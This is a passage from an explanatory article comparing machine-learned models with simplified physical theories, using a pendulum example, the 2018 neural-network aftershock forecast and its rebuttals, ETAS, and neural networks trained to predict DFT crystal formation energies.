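# When machine-learned models predict experiments better than simplified physical theories

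## Simplified theories, learned models and how they are compared

Models fitted to large collections of data now predict some measurements better than theories derived from physical principles. Researchers have reported this in seismology, materials science, quantum chemistry, hydrology, weather forecasting and structural biology. Even a correctly derived formula can predict worse than a curve fitted to old measurements without using any physics.

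A simplified theory derives its predictions strictly from physical principles and idealizing assumptions, such as that air exerts no drag or that a gas is a smooth fluid. If the assumptions are slightly false, the predictions will be slightly wrong even when the derivation is flawless, so a rigorously derived theory can predict experiments less well than a learned model. *Machine-learning-assisted modeling* (E, Han and Zhang, 2021) gives Euler's equations for the flow of gases as a great success of this kind of theory. The equations describe dense gases accurately and, for an ideal gas, need only one number from outside the theory. They fail for rarefied gases, in which a molecule travels a long way between collisions compared with the size of the system. Physicists have tried to extend them to rarefied gases since the mid-twentieth century, but no extension has been widely accepted.

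A learned model has a flexible form with many parameters, and a fitting procedure adjusts those parameters until the model's output matches known examples. A straight line fitted to some points is a very small version, with two parameters. A neural network, which chains together many simple adjustable operations, may have hundreds of millions. According to E and colleagues, neural networks appeal to physicists because they can approximate functions of very many variables, whereas the computation needed by older numerical methods grows exponentially with the number of variables.

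### A pendulum on the Earth and on the Moon

A swinging pendulum is about the smallest example in which both kinds of model can be right and wrong. For a weight on a light rod of length L, Newton's laws give

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle from the vertical in radians and g is the acceleration due to gravity. No combination of elementary functions solves this equation. Textbooks therefore replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly correct for small angles. The altered equation does have a simple exact solution, and its period (the time for one full swing there and back) is T = 2π√(L/g).

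For a pendulum 1 m long on Earth, the formula gives a period of 2.006 s. It does not include the amplitude, the largest angle of the swing, but wider swings take longer. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, note that the textbook formula gives too short a period at every amplitude, with an error that passes 0.1% at only 7°. Gatland (2007) tabulates the exact values in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*. At 60° the true period is 1.073182 times the formula's, or 2.153 s for this pendulum.

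As an illustration, the formula can be compared with a fitted model that contains no physics. The model is a straight line through the periods of two swings on Earth, one of 50° (2.106 s) and one of 70° (2.211 s). These periods are calculated from the exact equation for a frictionless pendulum, not measured.

| Swing of a 1 m pendulum | True period | Formula | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 55° | 2.128 s | 2.006 s | 2.132 s |
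| Earth, 60° | 2.153 s | 2.006 s | 2.158 s |
| Earth, 65° | 2.180 s | 2.006 s | 2.185 s |
| Earth, 15° | 2.015 s | 2.006 s | 1.922 s |
| Moon, 60° | 5.298 s | 4.937 s | 2.158 s |

Within the range of angles used to fit it, the line is about thirty times as accurate as the formula. At 15° the formula is more accurate, because the true curve flattens out at small angles while the line keeps falling. On the Moon, where gravity is about 1.62 m/s², the formula lengthens the period by the correct factor, √(9.81/1.62), or about 2.46. Its answer is still about 7% too short, for the same reason as on Earth. The line again gives 2.158 s, well under half the true period. Gravity is not among its inputs, and adding it would not have helped, since g had the same value in both swings used for the fit. A physicist could refit the line to lunar swings, but would first need to time some on the Moon.

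The formula's error at 60° comes from replacing sin θ with θ, not from Newtonian mechanics. Daniel Bernoulli's correction of 1749 multiplies the formula by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the amplitude in radians. Lima and Arun find that the corrected formula's error stays within about half a percent up to 60°. The line therefore predicts better than one approximation to the theory, over one range of angles and on one planet.

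### Five sources of error

When a prediction and a measurement disagree, the simplifying assumptions are only one suspect. Engineers who test flow simulations have a tidy way of listing the others. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, which presents an engineering standard for such tests, writes the gap between simulation and data as

E = S − D = δ(model) + δ(input) + δ(numerical) − δ(data),

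where S is the simulated value, D the measured one and each δ an error from one source. It helps to divide the input term in two, since a wrong constant and a badly measured experiment call for different repairs. That makes five sources.

- **Structural error** is the part of a theory's error that comes from its simplifying assumptions and remains with perfect inputs and parameters. For the pendulum at 60° it is −0.147 s.
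- **Wrong parameter values** are errors in the theory's constants. Using 10 m/s² for g in place of 9.81 shortens the predicted period by 0.019 s.
- **Wrong inputs** are errors in the description of the particular case. A rod that is really 1 cm longer than the experimenter believes has a period about 0.010 s longer.
- **Numerical error** arises when a computer solves the equations only approximately, for instance by advancing the pendulum in time steps that are too coarse.
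- **Measurement noise** belongs to the data. The measured period may be the thing that is off.

Measurement noise can completely hide a theory's error. Lima and Arun put the error of a hand-held stopwatch at about 0.2 s, the human reaction time. This is larger than the formula's structural error at 60°, so someone timing a single swing by hand could not tell that the formula was wrong. Timing ten swings and dividing by ten reduces the reaction error, but air drag narrows a wide swing, so the average period no longer corresponds to the starting amplitude. Lima and Arun avoided this by using a heavy lead cylinder on 1.5 m of sewing thread. The cylinder interrupted a laser beam at the bottom of each swing, which gave timings precise to milliseconds.

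Coleman's rule for such comparisons is to combine the uncertainties from inputs, numerics and data (as the square root of the sum of their squares) and compare the gap between prediction and measurement with the total. With the stopwatch, the total is about 0.2 s, so the gap of 0.147 s is not evidence of a structural error in the theory. With laser timing and a length known to within 1 cm, the total falls to about 0.01 s, so nearly the whole gap must be structural.

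Measurements can also share a bias that repetition does not remove. The US National Research Council chapter *Model Validation and Prediction* gives the example of a stopwatch that always runs slow. A learned model fitted to such timings would reproduce the bias, and it would score better for doing so when tested against further timings from the same watch.

Structural error is the hardest of the five to isolate, because a wrong parameter can compensate for it. Suppose an experimenter does not know g and picks the value that makes the textbook formula match the 60° swing, which is 8.52 m/s². That value is 13% too low, and with it the formula predicts a period of 2.153 s at 15°, when the true period is 2.015 s. Statisticians describe the parameters and the structural error as confounded (*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, 2026), and separating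 them takes prior knowledge of at least one.

### The fitted parts of physics-based models

The bogus value of g matters because many working models in the physical sciences contain numbers that researchers obtained in much the same way. A physics-based model is a computer model that solves physical equations, usually with some parts fitted to data. Climate models, the standard example, solve equations for the motion of the air on a grid that is far too coarse to represent cloud droplets or rising plumes. Modellers fill in those processes with parameterizations, which are simplified formulas with adjustable numbers, and then tune the numbers until the whole model resembles the observed climate. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (2017) treats this tuning as an essential part of building a model.

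There are many fitted numbers, and their values are often poorly constrained. Paul and Proistosescu worked with 31 of them from one American atmospheric model in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026): 11 for the physics of droplets and ice, 11 for convection and 9 for airborne particles. One factor, for how readily raindrops collect cloud water, has a default of 1 but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 10.

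They tested whether the parameter values that best fit the data are the correct ones. They ran a version of the model that covers a single column of air, using parameter values they had chosen, then treated the output as observations and tried to recover those values from it. The best-fitting parameters greatly reduced the mismatch with these "observations" but did not match the true values. A Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values instead of one best set, did better for some of the parameters. The data were synthetic and came from one location. Using synthetic data makes the failure more telling, if anything, because the model had the same equations that produced the data and therefore no structural error.

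The tuned parts of a model also depend on one another. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes replacing the cloud physics of the ICON climate model with a learned component. The developers also retuned parameters for turbulence, convection and cloud cover, because any change to the physics upsets the balance of the rest. In hydrology, Ahmadalipour notes in *The myth and reality of "physics-based" models in geosciences* that many rainfall models with a physical structure also use empirical rules for the soil, that these rules come from limited field experiments, and that errors can grow quickly in a climate or soil outside the range of the fit.

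Fitting parameters to data is a legitimate part of physics. *Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, notes that even the Standard Model of particle physics has free parameters, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, that physicists fix from data. But because simplified theories are also fitted, comparing one with a learned model rarely sets physics alone against data alone. In practice, the theory has a few dozen fitted numbers inside equations that conserve energy and mass, while the learned model has millions of fitted numbers and perhaps no such equations.

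### Held-out tests, baselines and distribution shift

A flexible enough model can reproduce every example used to fit it, including the noise, so agreement with those examples is very weak evidence that the model is accurate. A held-out test therefore compares the model's predictions with measurements that were not used to fit it. In the pendulum table, the evidence for the line comes from the swings at 55°, 60° and 65°, not from those at 50° and 70°, which were used to fit the line and which it passes through exactly.

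A common score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and measurement. On the three held-out swings, this error is 0.148 s for the formula and 0.005 s for the line.

A baseline is a simple method that a model must beat before its accuracy counts as an achievement. The formula is a poor baseline here, because even a constant prediction that ignores the angle is far more accurate. Always predicting 2.158 s, the average of the two fitted periods, gives a mean absolute error of 0.019 s. This constant is the right baseline, and the line beats it by a factor of about four, compared with thirty for the formula.

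Weather forecasters have a traditional baseline called persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today. For daily high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, the National Academies report that 90% of actual temperatures fell within 14°F of the persistence forecast, and 90% fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service forecast. The 8°F difference is a fair measure of how much the service's computer models and extra observations improve on persistence.

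Even a properly run held-out test shows how accurate a model is only under conditions like those in the test. Distribution shift is the use of a model under conditions that differ from those in the data it was fitted to, and the Moon is an extreme case. Milder cases are harder to judge. The National Academies imagine an experimenter who drops a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 m, fits a model with gravity and air drag to the timings, and then wants to predict the drop time of a softball from 100 m. The height is outside the range of the data. The softball is arguably within it, since its size and density lie between those of the other balls, but its surface is different and the model has no term for surfaces. How far to widen the stated uncertainty for such a prediction is, in their words, "an open question". They conclude that nobody should call a model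 "validated" without stating for which quantity, to what accuracy and over what range of conditions.

Physical theories also suffer from distribution shift wherever they have fitted parts. The formula transfers well to the Moon because it includes g explicitly and astronomers can supply the lunar value. With the fitted value of 8.52 in place of g, it would transfer no better than the line.

### Bias and variance

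The amount of data matters as much as its range. Suppose a model gives the prediction f̂(x) for conditions x, and Y is a new measurement under those conditions. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out the standard formula for the expected squared error:

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x)).

The first term is measurement noise, which no model can remove. Bias is how far the model's average prediction would be from the true value if researchers refitted the model many times, each time with fresh data. The last term, variance, is how much the predictions would differ from one fit to the next. Rigid models tend to have high bias and low variance, while flexible models tend to have the reverse, though more data reduces their variance.

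For the pendulum, the formula's bias at 60° is −0.147 s, which squares to 0.022, and its variance is zero because it does not depend on the timings. The line's bias there is tiny. If someone times each of the two swings once, with a stopwatch error of 0.2 s, the line's variance at 60° is 0.2²/2, or 0.020. The formula and the line then predict almost equally well, and the timing error alone has removed the line's thirtyfold advantage. At 30°, with a line through single stopwatch readings at 20° and 40°, the formula's squared bias is only about 0.001 while the line's variance is still 0.020, so the formula predicts much better even though it is false there.

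The model that predicts best is not necessarily the one closest to the truth. Shmueli shows that a wrong model can predict better than the correct one when the correct model's parameters cannot be estimated precisely from the data. Yarkoni (2017) makes the same point about psychology, where a biased and implausible model can often predict better than one closer to the real process. Simplified theories benefit from this effect when data are few and noisy, but their structural errors put them at a disadvantage when data are plentiful.

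### Prediction, explanation and understanding

A prediction states what the result of a measurement will be. An explanation describes why an outcome occurs and what would happen if conditions changed, though philosophers dispute what else it needs. Understanding means that a person grasps an explanation well enough to apply it to a new case and to notice where it stops holding.

A model can predict the motion of planets accurately without yielding the correct law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. On held-out systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means complete agreement, and were far better than two baselines, the planet's latest position and the average of its orbit. The researchers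 then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the equation that best summarized its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search instead returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as the cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not explain the failure.

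A network trained to fit data can learn to represent forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the original network's failure to do so to the format of its data. Each coordinate was entered as one of 7,000 separate labels, and nothing at the outset marked neighbouring labels as close together in space. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, the network came to fit ellipses, much as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it formed internal quantities that corresponded to Newtonian forces. However, they chose that restriction already knowing from Newton's equation that the next position depends only on the latest two.

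## Where aftershocks strike: a neural network against the Coulomb stress theory

A large earthquake sets off smaller ones around it for months or years. Simple empirical laws describe some features of these aftershocks well. Omori's law, published in 1894, describes how their frequency falls over time, and Båth's law gives the likely size of the largest. Their locations are harder to forecast. The usual physical explanation is the Coulomb stress theory, in which the main earthquake (the mainshock) brings some of the surrounding faults closer to slipping and moves others further from it. In 2018 a neural network predicted aftershock locations far better than this theory did, and newspapers around the world covered the result. Seven months later two researchers in Zurich matched the network's performance with a single neuron.

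### The Coulomb stress theory

A fault is a fracture whose two sides press against each other. Shear stress acts along the fracture and tends to slide one side past the other. Friction resists the sliding, and it is stronger when the sides press together harder. An earthquake changes both the shear stress and the pressure on every fault nearby, and the theory adds the two changes into one number:

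ΔCFS = Δτ + μ′Δσ.

ΔCFS is the change in Coulomb failure stress. Δτ is the change in shear stress in the direction the fault would slip. Δσ is the change in stress perpendicular to the fault, positive when it pulls the sides apart. μ′ is an effective coefficient of friction, often set at 0.4. Slip becomes more likely where ΔCFS is positive and less likely where it is negative.

Suppose an earthquake adds 0.10 MPa of shear stress to a fault and increases the pressure holding its sides together by 0.05 MPa. With μ′ = 0.4, ΔCFS is 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08 MPa, so the fault is closer to slipping. If the same fault tends to slip in the opposite direction, Δτ is −0.10 MPa and ΔCFS is −0.12 MPa, although the stress in the rock is the same.

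A map of ΔCFS therefore depends on several things that nobody measures directly. It needs a slip model, an estimate of how far each part of the mainshock fault moved. Seismologists infer this from seismic waves and ground movement, and different teams can get different answers for the same earthquake. To calculate stress from slip, they usually treat the crust as a uniform elastic block. They must also choose an orientation for the receiving faults, most of which are buried. They can assume that these faults all run parallel to the mainshock fault. *Static stress changes and the triggering of earthquakes* (King, Stein and Lin, 1994) instead considers the faults whose orientation makes them most likely to slip. That orientation depends on the stress already in the region, which must also be estimated.

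For a straight vertical fault whose sides slide horizontally, the typical map has lobes of raised stress extending from the two ends. It also has "stress shadows" along the sides of the fault, where ΔCFS is negative and aftershocks should be rare.

### How to score a map of aftershocks

The usual measure for such maps is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. For example, a map might have five cells, two of which later have aftershocks. A forecasting method scores those two cells 0.9 and 0.4, and the three quiet cells 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If every cell scoring above a threshold of 0.5 gets an alarm, the alarms cover one of the two aftershock cells (a true positive rate of 1/2) and one of the three quiet cells (a false positive rate of 1/3). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold.

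The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen aftershock cell scores higher than a randomly chosen quiet cell. The example has six such pairs, and the method puts five of them in the right order, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. It also does not depend on how rare aftershock cells are, so a method with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms.

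### The 2018 test

*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018) used 199 slip models of 118 mainshocks, some of which had more than one model. The Harvard and Google team divided the rock around each rupture into cubes 5 km on a side, out to 100 km horizontally and down to 50 km, and marked every cube that had at least one aftershock within a year. They trained the network on about three quarters of the mainshocks, with some 131,000 aftershocks in 4.7 million cubes, and held out the rest, with more than 30,000 aftershocks, for testing.

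The researchers calculated the stress change in each cube from the slip model, as they would for a Coulomb map. Six independent numbers describe the stress change at a point. The network's 12 inputs were the absolute values of these six numbers and the same values with a minus sign. Its output was a score between 0 and 1 for each cube. The network had six layers of 50 neurons and 13,451 adjustable parameters.

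On the test earthquakes, the network's AUC was 0.849, against 0.583 for Coulomb stress on faults parallel to the mainshock. For the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the scores were 0.956 and 0.544, and for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, they were 0.765 and 0.573. The team tried four sign conventions for Coulomb stress and kept the best one for each earthquake, which, if anything, helped the theory.

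Neither method was much use in practice. Aftershocks occurred in only 6% of the cubes where the network predicted them, and in 3% of those where the Coulomb stress theory did. The network still did better than chance, since under 2% of all the training cubes contained an aftershock.

DeVries and colleagues then looked for a physical meaning in the network's output. They gave it an idealized earthquake, with 1 m of slip on a straight fault 60 km long, and the network assigned a raised risk within about 10 km of the fault in every direction. There were no stress shadows. They compared this pattern with 40 simple measures, most of them measures of stress, and found three that each accounted for more than 98% of the variance in the network's output:

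- the maximum change in shear stress;
- the von Mises criterion, which engineers use to predict when metal will yield;
- the sum of the absolute values of the six stress numbers.

The 98% describes agreement with the network on idealized faults, not with real aftershocks. But on the real test data, the maximum shear stress and the von Mises criterion each had an AUC of 0.847 without any fitting. In a version of the test that left out cubes far below the rupture, both scored slightly higher than the network (0.838 against 0.833).

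Brendan Meade, the senior Harvard researcher on the team, told the Harvard Gazette in *Examining aftershocks with AI* (2018) that the work would "clearly upend the most dominant theory" and that the network had identified the physics worth studying. But Meade, DeVries and colleagues had published much of this a year earlier in *What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?* (2017), which ranked 38 stress measures on 213 slip models without using a neural network. Maximum shear stress was among the best, doing significantly better than chance in over 80% of the slip models. Coulomb stress was distinguishable from chance in only 51–64%.

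### One neuron and two parameters

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, repeated the test with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with one neuron. It turns a stress measure x into a score

P = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)),

and the fit has only β₀ and β₁ to adjust. With the sum of absolute stresses as x, the AUC was 0.85.

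Because P rises steadily with x, the neuron ranks the cubes in the same order as x does. The AUC depends only on that order, so the neuron had to score the same as the bare stress measure, whatever the fitted values of β₀ and β₁.

Their other experiment was more informative. They discarded stress altogether and used the distance r from the cube to the rupture and the average slip d on the fault, both in metres:

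P = 1/(1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)).

For an earthquake with 1 m of average slip, P falls from 0.71 at 10 km to 0.45 at 30 km and 0.19 at 100 km. If the slip is four times as large, each value of P occurs twice as far from the fault. P is not a true probability, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks. Of the cubes with P above 0.5, only about 5% had an aftershock. Within a single earthquake, d is the same for every cube, so the formula ranks cubes by their distance from the rupture. The formula's AUC was 0.86.

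| Method | Parameters fitted to aftershocks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress, faults parallel to the mainshock | 0 | 0.583 |
| Maximum change in shear stress | 0 | 0.847 |
| Von Mises criterion | 0 | 0.847 |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| One neuron, sum of absolute stresses | 2 | 0.85 |
| One neuron, distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

*Nature* published the criticism with a reply by Meade (2019). Synced's article *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes a passage from the reply, in which Meade answers that the close match between the network and a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". Mignan told Synced that this answer dismissed Occam's razor.

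Meade is right that the 2018 paper reports the match, including the AUC of 0.847 for the simple measures, but the reply is weaker as a defence of the network. If an unfitted formula does as well, and the same team had ranked it near the top a year before, the network added very little to the forecast or the physics. The distance rule also added something new, since it needed no stress calculation.

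In *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), the data scientist Rajiv Shah reported that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. A model normally does best on the data it was fitted to, so Shah suspected data leakage, meaning that information about the test answers had been available during training. *Nature* declined to correct the paper, saying that the team wanted insight into the natural world and was not concerned with "details of the algorithm design". DeVries and Meade told the journal that Shah's concerns had no scientific foundation.

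The test score could be higher without leakage, because scores varied widely between earthquakes, as Kobe and Chi-Chi show, and a random split could have put more of the easy ones in the test set. But leakage is still possible, even though the team kept each mainshock entirely in one set. The database includes the Joshua Tree and Landers earthquakes, which struck the same part of California about two months apart in 1992. Many of the same small earthquakes would count as aftershocks of both, so putting the two mainshocks in different sets would leak information between the sets.

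But leakage cannot explain why Coulomb stress did worse than the neural network. The von Mises criterion has no fitted parameters, so it cannot benefit from leaked answers, and it scored 0.847 on the same test.

### Why ignoring the sign helps

Seismologists knew long before 2018 that most aftershocks happen close to the rupture, on every side of it, and that they become rarer with distance, roughly as a power law. A Coulomb map with stress shadows predicts this pattern poorly, and an example with four cells is enough to show why.

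Two of the four cells lie near the rupture, one in a lobe at +0.5 MPa and one in a shadow at −0.5 MPa, and both have aftershocks. The other two lie far away, at +0.01 and −0.01 MPa, and have none. Ranked by Coulomb stress, the lobe cell comes first and the shadow cell last. Only two of the four pairings of a near cell with a distant one are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Ranking by the size of the stress change, ignoring its sign, puts both near cells above both distant ones and gives an AUC of 1.

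Any quantity that is large and positive all around the fault has this advantage, including maximum shear stress, the von Mises criterion, the sum of absolute stresses and closeness to the fault. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, point out that taking absolute values removes the pattern of positive and negative lobes from the stress field. To a first approximation, only the distance from the rupture and an overall scale set by the slip remain.

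The network's inputs were also absolute values, so it had to give identical scores to two places with exactly opposite stress changes. It could not have learned the Coulomb pattern of lobes and shadows even if real aftershocks had followed it perfectly. The absence of shadows from its map is therefore not evidence against them, although the low AUC of Coulomb stress is evidence against the shadows as the team calculated them.

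### Was it the theory or the calculation?

The Coulomb map in the 2018 test was one implementation of the theory, with parallel receiving faults, uniform rock and a friction coefficient of 0.4. A better choice of receiving faults might have produced a better score. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suggested assuming that the mainshock relieved all of the regional stress. This changes which fault orientations are most favourable near the rupture, and ΔCFS on faults with those orientations is positive all round the rupture. Mignan expected this method to give an AUC of about 0.85, but had not done the calculation and called the figure "only speculation at this point".

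Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, retested the theory with 289 slip models. They replaced the uniform rock with layers, which did not help, and allowed the orientation of the receiving faults to vary. Scores improved for larger aftershocks and for shorter periods after the mainshock, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The simple stress measures still beat Coulomb stress when the methods had to predict the number of aftershocks, not only whether a cell had any. These results count somewhat against Mignan's suggestion, though varying the receiving faults is not the same as assuming full relief of the regional stress.

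The simple stress measures also beat the distance-and-slip formula in this retest, so calculating stress from elastic theory does seem useful for predicting where aftershocks occur. The Coulomb method fails at the next step, when the seismologist picks a fault orientation and uses the sign of ΔCFS to say where aftershocks become more or less likely.

The most direct evidence on that step comes from aftershocks that occurred inside calculated stress shadows. Hardebeck and Harris (2025), in *Aftershocks in Stress Shadows are Inconsistent with Modeled Static Coulomb Stress Changes*, examined them for the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake in Japan and the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California. They tested four ways to rescue the theory:

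- The stress calculation is inaccurate, and the aftershocks were not really in a shadow.
- They happened on faults with unusual orientations, where Coulomb stress actually rose.
- They happened on faults with unusual friction.
- Earlier aftershocks, or slow slip after the mainshock, set them off.

None of the four alone could account for most of the shadow aftershocks, and together they accounted for only about half. The first three are errors in the theory's inputs and parameters, which better data could in principle correct. To explain the remaining aftershocks, Hardebeck and Harris suggest that the stress near a fault varies on scales too small for the models to capture, or that passing seismic waves trigger some earthquakes after a delay. Either explanation would mean that the theory has a structural error, because the standard calculation assumes smooth faults and ignores the waves.

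So in 2018 the network outperformed only one version of Coulomb theory, and a rule with two or three parameters would have done so just as easily. Seismologists later made a stronger case against the theory by changing its assumptions one at a time and examining what remained unexplained.

### Neural forecasts against ETAS

Coulomb stress was a weak opponent for another reason. The standard forecasting method for aftershocks is a statistical model called ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), which includes no stress calculation. It treats every earthquake as able to trigger others, which can trigger more in turn. In its basic form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

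λ(t) = μ + Σ K₀ e^(α(mᵢ − m_c)) (t − tᵢ + c)^(−p).

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, with times tᵢ and magnitudes mᵢ. The smallest magnitude in the catalogue is m_c, and K₀, α, c and p are fitted constants. With the values from Mignan and Broccardo's review (α = 2.04, c = 0.011 days, p = 1.08), a magnitude 6 earthquake directly triggers nearly eight times as many aftershocks as a magnitude 5. Their rate after one day is about twelve times their rate after ten days. Versions for mapping add a term that decreases with distance.

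Neural networks have not clearly beaten ETAS. An early success was RECAST, a network from the University of California, Santa Cruz and the Technical University of Munich. The Engineer reported in *Deep learning model boosts earthquake analysis* that RECAST outperformed ETAS on catalogues of about 10,000 earthquakes or more. In 2026, a wider benchmark by Stockman and colleagues compared neural models with ETAS across several catalogues and magnitude thresholds. According to *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026), the purely neural models did not consistently do better. *Deep Learning for Higher-Order Aftershock Forecasting in Near-Real-Time*, a conference abstract, also puts current machine-learning forecasts at about the level of ETAS.

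Weak baselines have continued to make neural networks in this field look better than they are. Of the 77 neural-network studies in Mignan and Broccardo's review, only 47% compared the network with any baseline. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) describes a network that predicted weekly earthquake counts on a map grid better than a linear model did. The advantage disappeared once the linear model had a separate constant for each grid cell, which in effect represented how active each place usually is.

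Physical models also have trouble outperforming ETAS. Mignan and Broccardo cite earlier work in which Coulomb-based forecasts alone did worse than statistical ones. Forecasts combining the two did better than the statistical ones, but only with high-quality data on the mainshock rupture. Hardebeck's *Spatial Clustering of Aftershocks Impacts the Performance of Physics-Based Earthquake Forecasting Models* attributes the difficulty of beating ETAS to the strong clustering of real aftershocks, which probably occurs because stress, fault strength and fluid pressure vary from place to place underground. Physical models usually leave this variation out. ETAS has no information about it either, but it raises its forecast around each new aftershock, so the forecast soon concentrates where earthquakes are occurring.

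## Energies of crystals: a network more accurate than quantum calculations

The aftershock network used physical theory only to calculate its inputs. Learned models in materials science depend much more on the theory they compete with. In 2022 a team at Northwestern University reported that a neural network trained almost entirely on results from density functional theory (DFT) had predicted the formation energies of crystals more accurately than DFT itself. DFT is the standard approximate method for computing the energy of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics.

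The formation energy of a compound is the energy change when it forms from its elements. For table salt it is −411 kJ per mole, or −2.13 electronvolts (eV) per atom, where the minus sign means the reaction releases energy. Chemists measure formation energies from the heat that reactions give off or absorb. Materials scientists also compute them for compounds that nobody has made, to decide which are worth trying to make. Small errors matter because a difference of about 0.1 eV/atom can separate a compound that is easy to make from one that nobody is likely ever to make, according to *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020).

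### How DFT computes a formation energy

The calculation subtracts the energy of the separate elements from the energy of the compound:

ΔH = (E − Σ nᵢμᵢ) / N.

E is the total energy of the crystal's repeating unit, which contains N atoms, including nᵢ of element i. The reference energy μᵢ is the energy per atom of pure element i. For salt, the references are sodium metal and chlorine gas, so the calculation requires the energies of solid salt, solid sodium and a chlorine molecule.

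Quantum mechanics determines all of these energies, but its basic equation is far too hard to solve directly for a crystal, because the unknown in it depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy depends only on the electron density n, which is a function of three coordinates however many electrons there are. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham wrote the energy of the electrons as

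E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + E_xc[n].

T is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and J is their repulsion if the electrons formed a smooth cloud of charge. A computer can calculate all three. The exchange-correlation energy E_xc covers everything else, mainly the ways in which electrons avoid one another. DFT would be exact if physicists had the exact formula for E_xc, but they have only approximations, called functionals. The main grades differ in how much information they use at each point in space:

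- The **local density approximation** uses only the electron density at the point.
- A **generalized gradient approximation (GGA)** also uses how steeply the density changes there. The most common GGA is PBE, from 1996. Its variant PBEsol gives better dimensions for crystals.
- A **meta-GGA** adds the local kinetic energy of the electrons. SCAN and its successor r²SCAN belong to this grade. They usually give better formation energies than PBE but take more computing time.

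Physicists derive some functionals from known properties of the exact functional and fit others partly to data. In both cases, the functional is the main idealizing assumption in the calculation and the main source of its structural error. Most large databases of computed crystals still rely on GGAs because these functionals take little computing time.

Much of the GGA error comes from the elements, not the compounds. Grindy, Meredig and colleagues (2013), in *Approaching chemical accuracy with density functional calculations*, note that the usual functionals give poor energies for reactions involving molecules. PBE, for example, binds the two atoms of an oxygen molecule too strongly, so the reference energy of oxygen is too low and every oxide looks less stable than it is.

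Researchers can correct some of this error by shifting the reference energies until the calculations fit measured formation energies. Reents, Bercx and Pizzi (2026), in *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs*, obtained a shift of −0.357 eV for each oxygen atom, which lowers the formation energy by 0.18 eV/atom in an oxide with equal numbers of metal and oxygen atoms. Such shifts reduced the average GGA error in their data from about 0.15 to 0.10 eV/atom. Two of the largest databases, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and the Materials Project, apply similar shifts. *A Simple Linear Relation Solves Unphysical DFT Energy Corrections* (2024) proposes an even simpler correction, which multiplies the PBE formation energy by 1.1.

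### Pretraining on theory, fine-tuning on measurements

In *Moving closer to experimental level materials property prediction using AI*, Jha, Gupta and colleagues (2022) had only 522 measured formation energies for training. Their 17-layer network took as input 271 numbers describing a crystal's composition and structure. Trained on the measurements alone, it had a mean absolute error of 0.327 eV/atom on 137 held-out measurements. A model this flexible has very high variance when trained on so few examples.

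The team therefore first trained the network on DFT results, which are plentiful. They then continued the training on the 522 measurements. These two steps are called pretraining and fine-tuning. For pretraining, they tried three databases: OQMD, the Materials Project and a smaller one called JARVIS.

| DFT database used for pretraining | DFT results | Error without measurements (eV/atom) | Error after fine-tuning (eV/atom) |
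|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.327 |
| JARVIS | about 20,000 | 0.147 | 0.087 |
| Materials Project | about 102,000 | 0.097 | 0.078 |
| OQMD | about 353,000 | 0.120 | 0.064 |

After training on OQMD alone, the network reproduced held-out DFT calculations from OQMD to within 0.042 eV/atom on average, but its error against experiment was 0.120 eV/atom. It had reproduced DFT's errors and added some of its own. Fine-tuning on a few hundred measurements nearly halved the error against experiment.

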